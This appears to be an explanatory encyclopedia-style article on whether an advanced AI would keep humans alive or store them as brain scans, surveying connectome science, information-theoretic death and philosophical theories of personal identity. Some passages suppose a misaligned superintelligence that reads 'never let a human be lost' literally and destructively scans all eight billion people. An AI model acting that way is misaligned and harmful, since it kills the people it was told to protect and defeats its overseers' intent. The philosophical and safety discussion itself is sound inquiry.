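# Whether advanced AI would preserve human lives or treat humans as reconstructible information

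## What it would mean to keep a person as stored information

Keeping a person as stored information means holding, in place of their living body, a record of their brain detailed enough for someone to rebuild them from it later. The idea has long been associated with cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In the study of advanced AI, it comes up in a hypothetical case where an AI system can scan people's brains and has the power to decide what happens to the eight billion people now alive. The system could keep them alive, or it could kill them or let them die. It could also scan them, before or instead of keeping them alive, and treat the scans as good enough.

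Keeping people only as stored information raises the predictive question of what an advanced AI would have reason to do. It also raises the evaluative questions of whether a person who exists only as data has survived and whether it would be acceptable to do this to anyone. Evidence about the AI's motives and the resources it would need is relevant to the prediction but cannot settle the evaluative questions, so people who agree about what an AI would do may still disagree about whether anyone died.

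The AI in this case is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. None exists at the end of November 2026, though some people in the industry think one is close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that month that superintelligence "is arriving", but he also said that current models still lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, as Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported expert opinion that it may come as soon as 2027. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Constantin (2026) dates to 30 November in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it,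 which suggests that they don't have it yet. *Beyond Human Intelligence*, from Outlook India, notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence, so people may well disagree about when it arrived even after it has.

Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies this danger, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans without knowing how to do so safely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more about centralised control of AI. A misaligned AI need not look hostile. If instructed never to let a human being be lost, it might sincerely try to comply by scanning people and storing the information.

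### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What exists afterwards | Does anyone have experiences? |
|---|---|---|
| Living humans kept alive | People with working bodies and brains | Yes |
| Uploads kept running | Working computer models of particular people's brains; the scanning may have destroyed the brains themselves | Only if a running computer model can be conscious, which is disputed |
| Stored records kept but never run | Data files or preserved brains, with nothing running | No |
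| Nothing kept | No people, and nothing from which to rebuild them | No |

An actual AI could mix these cases. It might scan everyone but leave them alive, keeping the records only as backups, or it might store most people and run a few. "Kept alive" is also a low bar, since it covers everything from life as it is now to captivity with good care.

People stored as files that nobody is running have no experiences, just as if they didn't exist, but somebody could still run the files. The file itself doesn't show whether this will happen, since a file that nobody will ever run can be identical, bit for bit, to one that somebody will run in a thousand years. Someone who agreed to storage in the hope of waking up again would therefore be relying on the future conduct of whoever holds the file, as well as on the quality of the scan.

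### Records, maps and running copies

A stored record is static data, or a preserved brain, from which a person might later be rebuilt. Reconstruction means building the person, or a working copy of them, from that record. The record is like a music file, which makes no sound until something plays it.

The best-developed kind of brain record is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They preserve the dead brain with chemicals, remove it, and cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each section with an electron microscope or a similar instrument. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct errors where the software has joined two cells or lost the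 end of one.

Scanning a brain connection by connection destroys it with present methods, so an AI using them could not scan a person this way and keep that person alive. Harmless methods such as MRI cannot make out single neurons. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, reports that a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and co-workers concluded that measurement is a greater obstacle than computing power. Mapping every connection in a whole living human brain is not realistic at present. No one knows whether a superintelligence could invent a harmless way to do it. This matters because an AI that could copy people harmlessly would not need to choose between copying a person and keeping that person alive.

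A connectome is also an incomplete record. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the map shows which neurons touch which and how many times, but not how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, or what happens when a chemical such as octopamine floods the circuit. Anyone who wants to run a brain from the map has to get that information elsewhere.

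Work on the fruit fly shows what keeping a brain as stored information involves. In 2024, researchers finished mapping the brain of an adult female fly, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses (the contacts where neurons pass signals). Philip Shiu and others turned the map into a working model. Each neuron in the model follows one simple equation, by which it gathers current, leaks some of it, fires at a threshold, and resets. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. The thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the modellers switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. They tested the model's predictions on living flies and confirmed some but not all of them.

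In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and published a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself, turns towards a smell and eats. Троицкий вариант — Наука stresses the need to distinguish between what in the video follows from the measured brain and what engineers wrote around it. This distinction would matter more for any person rebuilt from a connectome, because whatever the builder filled in with a standard value would not have come from that person.

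Whole brain emulation is the more demanding goal of building a computer model that reproduces one particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. An upload is a running emulation made from a particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain when given the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by going through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail.

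A language model trained on someone's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory trace or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. The model is a digital imitation, a copy of someone's speech or choices made without any brain data. An AI that kept only people's messages and videos would be keeping material for imitations.

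Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of a brain's neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so a model could omit more than eight billion and still qualify. The threshold is meant to make research projects easier to compare, and the report expressly leaves aside whether such a model would preserve personality.

Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 16,000 identified cells in it, including 104 neurons that people had fully checked. Teams have run simulations approaching human scale on large computers, but these were hardware tests that used simplified neurons and no actual person's wiring. Storage would also be a problem. Images of one human brain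 would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), so eight billion brains would need around 2 × 10³¹ bytes. The best compression in the report, a factor of up to 128, would still leave more than 10²⁹ bytes.

News from later in 2026 does not change this. In September, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's central nervous system with over 166,000 neurons, the largest complete map so far according to Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Leong puts the number of connections at about 125 million, but IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* puts it at more than 300 million. In November, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), this will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours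 of scans from roughly 100 people. The team has yet to collect the scans, which will take five years, and the model will not emulate any one of the people scanned.

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a contributor to the 2025 report expects the first human brain to run on a computer within a few decades rather than a few years. That estimate is of limited use here because this scenario assumes a superintelligence that could do the research itself.

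### When a scanned person counts as dead

People have never had a single, fixed definition of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes disagreement about whether the thing that dies is a human organism or a person with a mental life. Doctors use two main standards, the loss of circulation and breathing and the loss of brain function, and a patient can be dead by one but not the other. Jahi McMath was dead under California law in 2013, on neurological grounds. Doctors in New Jersey declared her dead again in 2018, after her circulation and breathing had stopped.

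In 1992 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a criterion for death meant to hold regardless of the medicine available at the time, and he restates it in *Information-Theoretic Death*. A person is dead in this sense only when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so badly disrupted that no one could, even in principle, work out what those memories and that personality were and restore the person to a functioning state. Merkle gives the example of a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working at once, but a sufficiently patient engineer could still recover the data on its disk. The data would be lost if the disk were burned and the ashes stirred.

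Merkle's examples show how information-theoretic death differs from clinical death, which doctors pronounce at the bedside, and from legal death, which is a civil status. A sailor living on a desert island may be legally dead while in perfect health. A patient who has refused resuscitation is clinically and legally dead once the heart stops, even though doctors could still restart it. Someone who has been cremated is dead by all three standards. Someone whose brain has been chemically fixed and then stored at −135 °C is clinically and legally dead, but the fine structure of the brain may be intact, and Merkle thinks information-theoretic death is unlikely.

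The argument behind the criterion has three premises: a mind depends on a particular brain, a brain is a physical object, and a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of limited size. If all three are true, a digital file could describe a mind completely. Concluding that keeping the file keeps the person also requires the pattern view, which holds that a person continues wherever the organisation that carries their memories and character continues. *Defining Death*, a short essay on brain preservation, shifts the criterion slightly, to the irreversible loss of the information in the brain that the person values. Under that version, one of two people with the same injury might count as dead and the other as alive.

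Nobody can yet apply Merkle's test with confidence to a borderline case. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so it is also unclear whether a given scan has captured enough. An AI using the test would have to answer this question first, and if it answered wrongly, it would store data on eight billion people without preserving any of them.

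The words "in principle" matter a great deal if nobody ever runs the records. In some organ donations, surgeons begin about five minutes after the heart stops, although doctors could perhaps have restarted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the justification, which is that the loss of circulation is permanent because it will not return by itself and nobody is going to restore it. Critics reply that a decision not to act cannot make somebody dead. The same dispute applies to a file that an AI has decided never to open. The person is dead by the standard of permanence, because nobody will bring them back, but by Merkle's standard they are not dead for as long as the file is readable, even if they never have another thought. Anyone who finds this odd kind of survival worthless has a reason to doubt that Merkle's criterion captures what people fear about dying.

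### Where prediction and evaluation part

If the AI instructed never to let a human being be lost understands "lost" as Merkle defines death, it could scan all eight billion people by a method that destroys their brains, check that every file is complete, and store copies in several places. It would count no deaths and might sincerely believe that it had saved everyone. By current medical and legal standards, all eight billion would be dead, and most people alive today would probably say that the AI had killed them. They could still agree with the AI on every physical fact. Knowing what the AI did and why would fully answer the predictive question but leave the evaluative question unresolved.

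An AI might also keep a digital copy of humanity as a record of how Earth used to be, without caring whether anyone survived. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions this possibility. It includes a grim joke that if aliens one day bought the record and ran it, the digital humans in their zoo could debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died". The page does not treat this as a happy ending. But if the pattern view is correct, those people would have survived even though the AI never tried to save them.

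An AI's view of what counts as survival may affect how it treats people. A system that regards a complete scan as the person has less reason to protect the body than one that regards the scan as a record of someone who has died. Anyone forecasting the system's behavior therefore needs to know which view it holds, whether or not that view is true. The truth of the view still matters to the people being scanned, because it determines whether they would survive the loss of their bodies.

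## Arguments that a person persists as a pattern of information

The pattern view, which says a person's survival depends on the organisation of their mind, has had defenders since at least 1950. They disagree about whether the pattern has to be active and how it has to pass from the earlier person to the later one. Both disagreements affect what the view implies for someone an AI keeps only as a file.

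### Transmitting a person

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an early version of this argument in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). "We are not stuff that abides," he writes, "but patterns that perpetuate themselves." He points out that food and air become tissue and later leave the body, while the body keeps its temperature, blood chemistry and hormones steady. He takes the pattern that this regulation maintains to be what makes someone the same individual over time.

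Wiener saw no reason in principle why a machine could not transmit the pattern of a human body and brain, as radio transmits patterns of sound, to a receiver that would rebuild it in new matter. He considered the obstacles technical. The message would be enormous, since the genes in a single germ cell carry at least as much information as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and everything the person had learned would add to that. A probe that scanned every part of the body would also destroy tissue, and slowing the body enough to keep it stable during the scan would usually kill it. The receiver would have to reproduce the body's structure in a form that could continue the processes already under way in the body and mind.

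The roboticist Hans Moravec named the two sides of the dispute "body identity" and "pattern identity". *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes body identity as the position that a person is defined by the stuff of their body, so only continuity of that stuff preserves them. Moravec defends pattern identity, both there and in his book *Mind Children* (1988), as the position that the essence of a person is the pattern and process going on in their head and body. He asks the reader to imagine a fax machine for people, which takes a traveller apart molecule by molecule and sends instructions for assembling a duplicate. The machine kills the traveller if body identity is right, but transmits the traveller without ever destroying them if pattern identity is right.

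The best-known version is the teletransporter in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller on Earth presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the recording by radio to Mars, where a replicator makes a new brain and body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Parfit then supposes a newer scanner that leaves the traveller alive on Earth. The traveller can talk to his replica on Mars by intercom, but the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. Someone who accepted the original trip as a way of travelling may find it harder to tell this man that he has nothing to fear.

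### Parfit's criterion

In Parfit's terms, a direct psychological connection holds when, for example, someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps an earlier belief or trait. Psychological connectedness is the holding of such connections, and it comes in degrees. It is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

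Parfit needed the chains because people forget. In an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer who remembers the flogging, and then an old general who remembers being an officer but has forgotten the flogging. Memory connects the general to the boy only by a chain through the officer.

On the psychological criterion, as Parfit states it, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if three conditions hold:

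1. The two are psychologically continuous.
2. The continuity has the right kind of cause.
3. No one else is psychologically continuous with that past person too.

Parfit distinguished three versions of the condition that psychological continuity must have the right kind of cause. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which is the continued existence of the brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. The teletransporter kills the traveller on the narrow version but transports him on the other two. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls the narrow version arguably the standard view of personal identity. Parfit thought the choice between the versions mattered little. A treatment that usually fails but completely cures a few patients leaves them as healthy as a reliable treatment would. He thought that psychological continuity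 was likewise no worse for having an abnormal or unreliable cause, and he concluded that destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival.

If any cause is acceptable, the same brain need not carry the person from one time to the next. A radio beam or a disk in a vault could do so instead. But there still has to be a causal link. If a freak accident gave a stranger a brain exactly like the traveller's, the stranger would seem to remember the traveller's childhood but would not be continuous with him, because those apparent memories would not have come from the traveller's experiences.

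### The argument from turnover and from pauses

The main argument for the pattern view starts with the body's turnover of matter. Wiener cites tracer experiments showing that every component of the body exchanges its material faster than physiologists had long believed. Most neurons last a lifetime as cells, but they too replace most of their molecules. People survive this turnover, so a person cannot be a particular collection of atoms.

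Unbroken brain activity does not seem to be necessary for a person to persist. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, halt the circulation, make the repair, and rewarm the patient. Patients wake with their memories and character. The arrangement of cells and connections lasts through both this pause and the turnover of the brain's matter. Defenders of the pattern view conclude that this arrangement carries the person, and that anyone who rebuilt it elsewhere would bring the person back.

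To extend this to computers, the defender also has to show that a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), excerpted from a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines engineers gradually replacing a brain's neurons with silicon parts that have the same inputs and outputs, so that the person's behaviour never changes. He considers three possibilities. Consciousness might vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, which seems absurd. It might fade while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed, which would make them wildly wrong about their own experience. Or it might remain throughout. Chalmers finds the last option by far the most plausible and infers that a full upload would be conscious too. He assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. A sceptic can add that the person's insistence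 proves little, because parts with the same inputs and outputs would make them say the same things whatever happened to their experience.

Ordinary turnover shows that a person can survive the gradual replacement of the brain's matter, and deep-cooling surgery shows that a person can survive a pause in brain activity. In both cases the same brain is there the whole time, so neither separates the brain's organisation from the brain itself. The argument therefore doesn't show that a person whose brain is destroyed could survive as a stored record.

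Chalmers himself points out that having the same organisation is not enough to be the same person. If he had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same organisation and the same kinds of experience, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. A defensible pattern view therefore needs something like Parfit's condition about causes. If any kind of cause is allowed, a scan meets that condition because it came from the person scanned, while an unrelated twin fails it because he did not come from Chalmers.

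### One record, two people

Suppose an AI keeps a record of a woman called Ada, and engineers build two people from it. If each of them is Ada, then they are the same person, because identity is transitive (if a = b and b = c, then a = c). But they are obviously two people, since one can die while the other lives. So Ada cannot be both of them. Neither has a better claim to be Ada than the other, which seems to mean that she is neither, although either of them alone would have counted as Ada.

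Chalmers turns this kind of case into an argument that a person does not survive an upload that destroys the brain. Engineers upload Dave without harming him, leaving BioDave, who has Dave's body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. DigiDave doesn't seem to be Dave, since BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave Dave.

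Wiener and Moravec both accepted that a person could be copied. Wiener saw no inconsistency in one individual forking into two who share a past and then grow apart, as happens when an early frog embryo splits and each cell becomes a whole frog. Moravec compares a person to a message, which remains one message however many times it is printed. On his account, two fresh copies are one person, and destroying one of them immediately is no loss, but killing one after both have lived for a year is the murder of a unique human being. He admits that it is about as hard to say when one person becomes two as it is to say when a fetus becomes a person. The message comparison avoids the problem of copies at the first instant, but it no longer helps once there are two people with equal claims to be Ada.

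A harder case shows what the more careful replies imply. Ada's record sits in a vault for a thousand years. Engineers then run it, using standard values for the strengths of her synapses because they can't read the real ones. Fifty years later, engineers learn to read the real strengths from the same record and run it again. The first copy is still alive, but the second resembles Ada more closely.

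Parfit replies that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagines surgeons transplanting the two halves of a patient's brain into two different bodies. If only one transplant succeeded, the patient would survive, as people survive a hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove half the brain to treat epilepsy. If the other transplant succeeded too, that could hardly mean the patient had died. So the patient's relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in survival, even though the patient can't be identical to both. Parfit called this Relation R. It consists of psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause, and he held that any cause is enough for what matters in survival.

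In Ada's case, the thousand years make no difference, because relation R requires the later mind to depend on the earlier one but sets no limit on the delay. The late copy has more direct connections to Ada than the early copy does, so it contains more of what matters. Its arrival takes nothing away from the early copy. This seems to be the best of the replies, because no one's prospects depend on what happens to somebody else. But most people think they want to wake up themselves, and Parfit has to persuade them that this was never quite what was worth wanting. He also doesn't settle which copy would own Ada's house. Chalmers raises the same worry about DigiDave's rights.

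Robert Nozick kept the concept of personal identity but proposed a different test for it. Under the closest-continuer theory in his *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), someone is Ada if they grew out of her closely enough and nobody else at the time has an equal or better claim, so in a tie neither is Ada. Nozick's example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whose members fled the Nazis. A few exiles meeting in Istanbul might reasonably believe they were now the Circle, but they would be wrong if a larger group was meeting in America. Under this theory, if uploading destroys Dave's brain, then the upload, DigiDave, is Dave, but if the biological original, BioDave, survives, then he is still Dave. Chalmers notes the usual objection that this makes a person's survival depend on facts about someone else.

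The complaint is especially serious in Ada's case. For fifty years the early copy is the only candidate, so she is Ada if the synapse estimates were good enough. When the late copy wakes up, a defender of Nozick's theory can compare both women with Ada as she was when the AI scanned her. The late copy is then Ada, and the early copy stops being Ada overnight because of something engineers did in another building. The defender could instead compare both women with Ada as she was the day before, which means with the early copy. The early copy then stays Ada, and the better reconstruction has come too late. The defender could also judge by the whole history and say that the early copy never was Ada. But then nobody could know during those fifty years whether the woman who woke up was Ada, since the answer depended on what engineers would do later. None of these answers gives Ada much reason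 to care about the copy that the theory selects.

Some defenders of uploading accept branching identity. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, recommend the view that a mind can split into several descendants of equal standing. This fits Ada's case if being her descendant is different from being her, but then the reply comes close to Parfit's. A defender who wants to keep identity could use David Lewis's argument in "Survival and Identity" (1976) that when a person splits, there were two people all along, sharing one body until the split. On that account, two people would have sat in the scanner under Ada's name because engineers would run the file twice a thousand years later, and there would have been nine if the engineers had run it nine times.

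Giving copies equal standing is also awkward when they differ in accuracy. If the early copy got half of Ada's synapses wrong, it would be odd to rank her equally with the late copy. Branching identity therefore needs a rule for how inaccurate a copy can be and still count as a branch. Nozick needs such a rule too, since a continuer has to be close enough. Parfit doesn't need a cutoff, because he can say that the early copy has less of what matters.

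### Rebuilding someone from recordings and writings

Accuracy becomes a harder question without a good brain scan. Chalmers calls building an upload of someone from records "reconstructive uploading". The records might include brain scans, medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings, and what other people said about them. He thinks a superintelligence might reconstruct much of a person from these, because human brains are similar enough to rule out many possibilities. In his example, it rebuilds Einstein. An optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that the AI had at best made a copy of him.

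He suggests that anyone who accepts uploading from a scan can view reconstruction from other records in much the same way. That inference seems hasty, because the AI has to fill in whatever the letters and videos leave out. Suppose Ada's letters describe a dog that bit her. The AI can give the new Ada a memory of the bite, and it can infer that barking made her nervous. Both details trace back to something that happened to Ada. But the letters never name her best friend at the age of six, so the AI picks a name that was common at the time. Even if the name is right, nothing in Ada's life caused the AI to choose it. The new Ada's memory of the friend therefore isn't a connection to Ada by Parfit's criterion, even if the criterion allows any kind of cause.

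If an AI has to guess at missing facts, many possible people also fit the record. If twenty independent yes-or-no facts about Ada are missing, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible people fit the record equally well. An AI with enough computing power could run every one. They would disagree about Ada's childhood, and at most one would be right, but neither that one nor the AI could tell which it was.

Parfit's definition of strong connectedness suggests roughly how much detail a reconstruction of Ada could lack and still be her on the pattern view. If the reconstruction is treated as the next day of her life, it would need at least half as many direct connections to the old Ada as people normally have to themselves from one day to the next. A reconstruction from a shelf of letters would fall far short of this, while one from a scan that recorded the strengths of her synapses might reach it. But Parfit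 did not think any such threshold marked a deep difference. In one of his thought experiments, a surgeon swaps a person's memories for a stranger's a few at a time. The person is clearly still there near the start and clearly gone at the end. In the middle, he thought, whether they have survived is an empty question, because there is no further fact that would answer it.

On a looser version of the pattern view, a much less detailed record would be enough to preserve a person. Moravec describes a computer worn like a pair of glasses that watches its owner for years, learns to anticipate their every move, and imitates them well enough to fool their friends on the telephone. When the owner dies, it moves into a robot body and takes over their life. He lists this among the ways of transferring a mind. But he defines a person as the pattern and process going on in their head and body, and the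 computer mostly records what the owner does, so without brain data the result is a digital imitation.

### Gradual replacement and scan-and-copy

People who distrust uploading often accept it if it happens gradually. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) describes a robot surgeon that works down through the brain layer by layer. It models each layer on a computer and lets the conscious patient press a button to switch between the tissue and the model. When the patient can feel no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient has not lost their train of thought.

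Chalmers argues that if engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, it is hard to believe that any single month kills him, so he should still be there at the end. If he would also survive the same process over hours, minutes or seconds, it is not obvious why he would die when the engineers replace everything at once. Chalmers regards this and the BioDave argument as strong cases for opposite conclusions. He is reasonably confident that a person survives gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that a person also survives destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

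Wiley and Koene think that this preference for the gradual procedure is a mistake. They are answering critics who accept that scanning and copying would work perfectly but say that the original person would still die. To simplify the comparison, Wiley and Koene assume that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They connect the two with an intermediate case, in which tiny devices settle beside every neuron and all take over at the same instant.

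Instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy differ most obviously in distance, since a copied brain may be across the room or on another planet. But each replacement device also sits tens of microns from the original neuron, and over a whole brain these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. A critic who relies on distance would have to say how far is too far, or else that a person can partly survive and partly become someone new, depending on where the new brain is.

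Instantaneous and gradual replacement of a brain's neurons differ in speed, but Wiley and Koene argue that this difference does not determine whether the person survives. Even a procedure lasting 100 days would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, and one lasting a day would have to replace about a million. If slow replacement preserves the person and fast replacement kills them, there must be a speed at which replacement becomes fatal, or a range of speeds at which people partly survive, although the finished brains would be identical. They conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does, and they favour the view that both do.

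Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has long predicted that people will merge with machines, draws a less comfortable conclusion from the same parallel, which shows that two procedures are alike but not which of them to trust. In *Who am I + What am I*, he argues that gradual replacement would also be the end of him, because it leaves a new person and no old one. But his body replaces itself all the time, so he wonders whether somebody else is constantly taking his place.

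Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters because it affects immanent causation, in which an object's earlier state brings about its own later state. A tree survives losing and regrowing its leaves, but if somebody replaced all its cells in an instant, the result would be a new tree. New parts become part of the old object by working alongside its old parts for a while. In Weber's toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to count as an old one. After ten units, old parts make up 97% of the object if one part is replaced per unit, 85% if five are, and 70% if ten are. If all the parts are replaced at once, the figure is zero, and nothing of the old object is left to bring about the new state.

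Weber therefore thinks people can reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. This breaks Wiley and Koene's chain only for those who think survival requires a continuing brain or something like one. Someone who accepts any cause can agree with everything Weber says about trees and deny that it matters for people. Weber also has to say how long a new neuron takes to become an old part. If a hundredth of a second of ordinary activity is enough, then replacing the whole brain in one minute would count as gradual by his standard, though few people would call it slow, because old parts would make up more than 99.9% of the brain throughout.

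Weber's conclusion counts against the view that an AI could preserve people by keeping records of them, because a stored scan has no continuing brain. Wiley and Koene's conclusion is more favourable to that view, but the procedures they compare all end with a working brain, and an AI that only scans people has not completed any of them.

### A record that nobody runs

Wiener holds that a person is a pattern that maintains itself, and he compares the individuality of a body to that of a flame rather than a stone. A file doesn't regulate itself or resist decay, so someone else has to maintain the disk. On his view, a stored record seems to be a message from which a receiver could make a person, but the record alone is not a person.

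Moravec's position is less clear. He writes that if the process is preserved, he is preserved, but a tape in a drawer preserves no process. He also writes that people are not dead until the last copy of them is erased, which would make the tape enough. In his puzzle about a fax machine for people, someone forgets to switch on the receiver, and he describes the traveller as dead although the message is still on its way. These remarks are consistent only if "not dead" means something weaker than "preserved", such as "could still come back".

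Wiley and Koene's comparison with books and songs offers another way to defend the view that Ada survives in an unused file. A song is the same song in every recording, and it doesn't stop existing when nobody plays it. If a person were a pattern like that, Ada would exist for as long as her file did. But an abstract pattern may not need a file. If every score of a song were burned, nobody could play it, but philosophers could still disagree about whether the song existed. Ada might likewise survive the destruction of every record of her, in which case the AI would not need to keep one. That is presumably not the kind of survival people want when they hope not to die.

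An unused file counts for less on Parfit's account, because relation R holds between someone at one time and someone at a later time, and while Ada's record sits in the vault there is no later person. She loses nothing if engineers wait a thousand years to run the record, but if they never run it, relation R never holds between her and anyone after the scan, however good the scan was. The possibility of running the record does not help her, just as a working teletransporter on Earth does not help a traveller when nobody has built a replicator on Mars.

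A defender of the unused record could say that Ada is in the same condition as the surgical patient whose brain has gone silent, but for longer. But surgeons restarted the circulation of every such patient who later woke. When they can't restart it, the hospital records a death in the operating theatre, although for a while the patient's brain may be as intact as the brains of patients who woke. By Merkle's criterion, that patient dies only later, in the mortuary, when the brain's structure has decayed beyond recovery.

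## Objections from the body and the living brain

On the biological view, a person is a living organism and ends when that organism dies, so the patient who died in the operating theatre was gone well before the brain decayed in the mortuary. The state of the brain's connections makes no difference. Other people may distrust uploading because they think that a brain can't work without a body, that only living things have experiences, or that nobody could copy a brain exactly enough. These claims are independent of one another, and some are much stronger objections to a running upload than to a stored file.

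### People as animals

The philosopher Eric Olson defends a form of the biological view called animalism. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, means by it that each of us is identical with a human organism. The person and the organism are one thing, not two things in the same place. Applied to Ada, the woman whose record sat in the vault, his argument has three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in Ada's chair.
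2. That animal is thinking.
3. Ada is the only thinking being in the chair.

If all three are true, Ada is the animal. Denying that the animal exists would mean denying that there are any organisms. Anyone who says the animal can't think has to explain what stops it, since it has a healthy brain and a good education. The remaining option is that two beings in the chair are thinking the same thoughts, which philosophers call the problem of too many thinkers. Ada then couldn't tell which of them she is, because if she thinks "I am a person, not an animal", the animal mistakenly thinks the same thing for the same reasons.

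Animalism, the view that people are organisms, implies that people can't travel as data. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that a scan may leave an organism unharmed or destroy it completely, but either way doesn't move it. Like Weber, he holds that a material thing can replace all its parts over time but not all at once. So if Ada is an organism and she has died, her record describes someone who no longer exists, and an upload made from it is somebody new. Gradually replacing her neurons with chips wouldn't save her either. Olson holds that no animal can be even partly inorganic, so an artificial leg makes the animal smaller and attaches something to it. By the same reasoning, the chips would not become part of Ada, and the animal would shrink until it had no brain.

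The usual objection to animalism is a thought experiment in which surgeons move Ada's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another head. Most people say that Ada goes with it, because whoever wakes up remembers her life. But the animal stays behind without a cerebrum, perhaps still breathing. If Ada and the animal can be separated, they were never the same thing. Olson replies that this intuition is natural but unreliable. It is natural because nobody performs such operations in real life, so having someone's memories is conclusive evidence of being that person. He adds that having Ada's memories cannot always be enough to make someone Ada, since two patients could each receive half of her cerebrum.

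Others argue that the extra thinker is not a problem. Olson reports Harold Noonan's proposal that "I" refers only to persons, so when the animal thinks "I am a person", it thinks something true about Ada. Sutton, in *The Supervenience Solution to the Too-Many-Thinkers Problem*, argues that we should expect two things that share their thinking parts to share their thinking. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit held that a person is roughly the size of a brain. *Who Doesn't Have a Problem of Too Many Thinkers?* explains that, on their view, the brain-sized person does the thinking, and the animal thinks only in the sense that it has a part that thinks.

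McMahan and Parfit's reply fits the transplant case well, but it does not support the claim that people survive uploading. A brain is a lump of tissue, and Olson notes that it can no more turn into data than a whole animal can. The reply could, however, matter a great deal to someone whose brain is in storage. If Ada is her brain, a perfect scan of it is only a description of her, while the well-preserved brain in a vault may be Ada herself in very bad condition.

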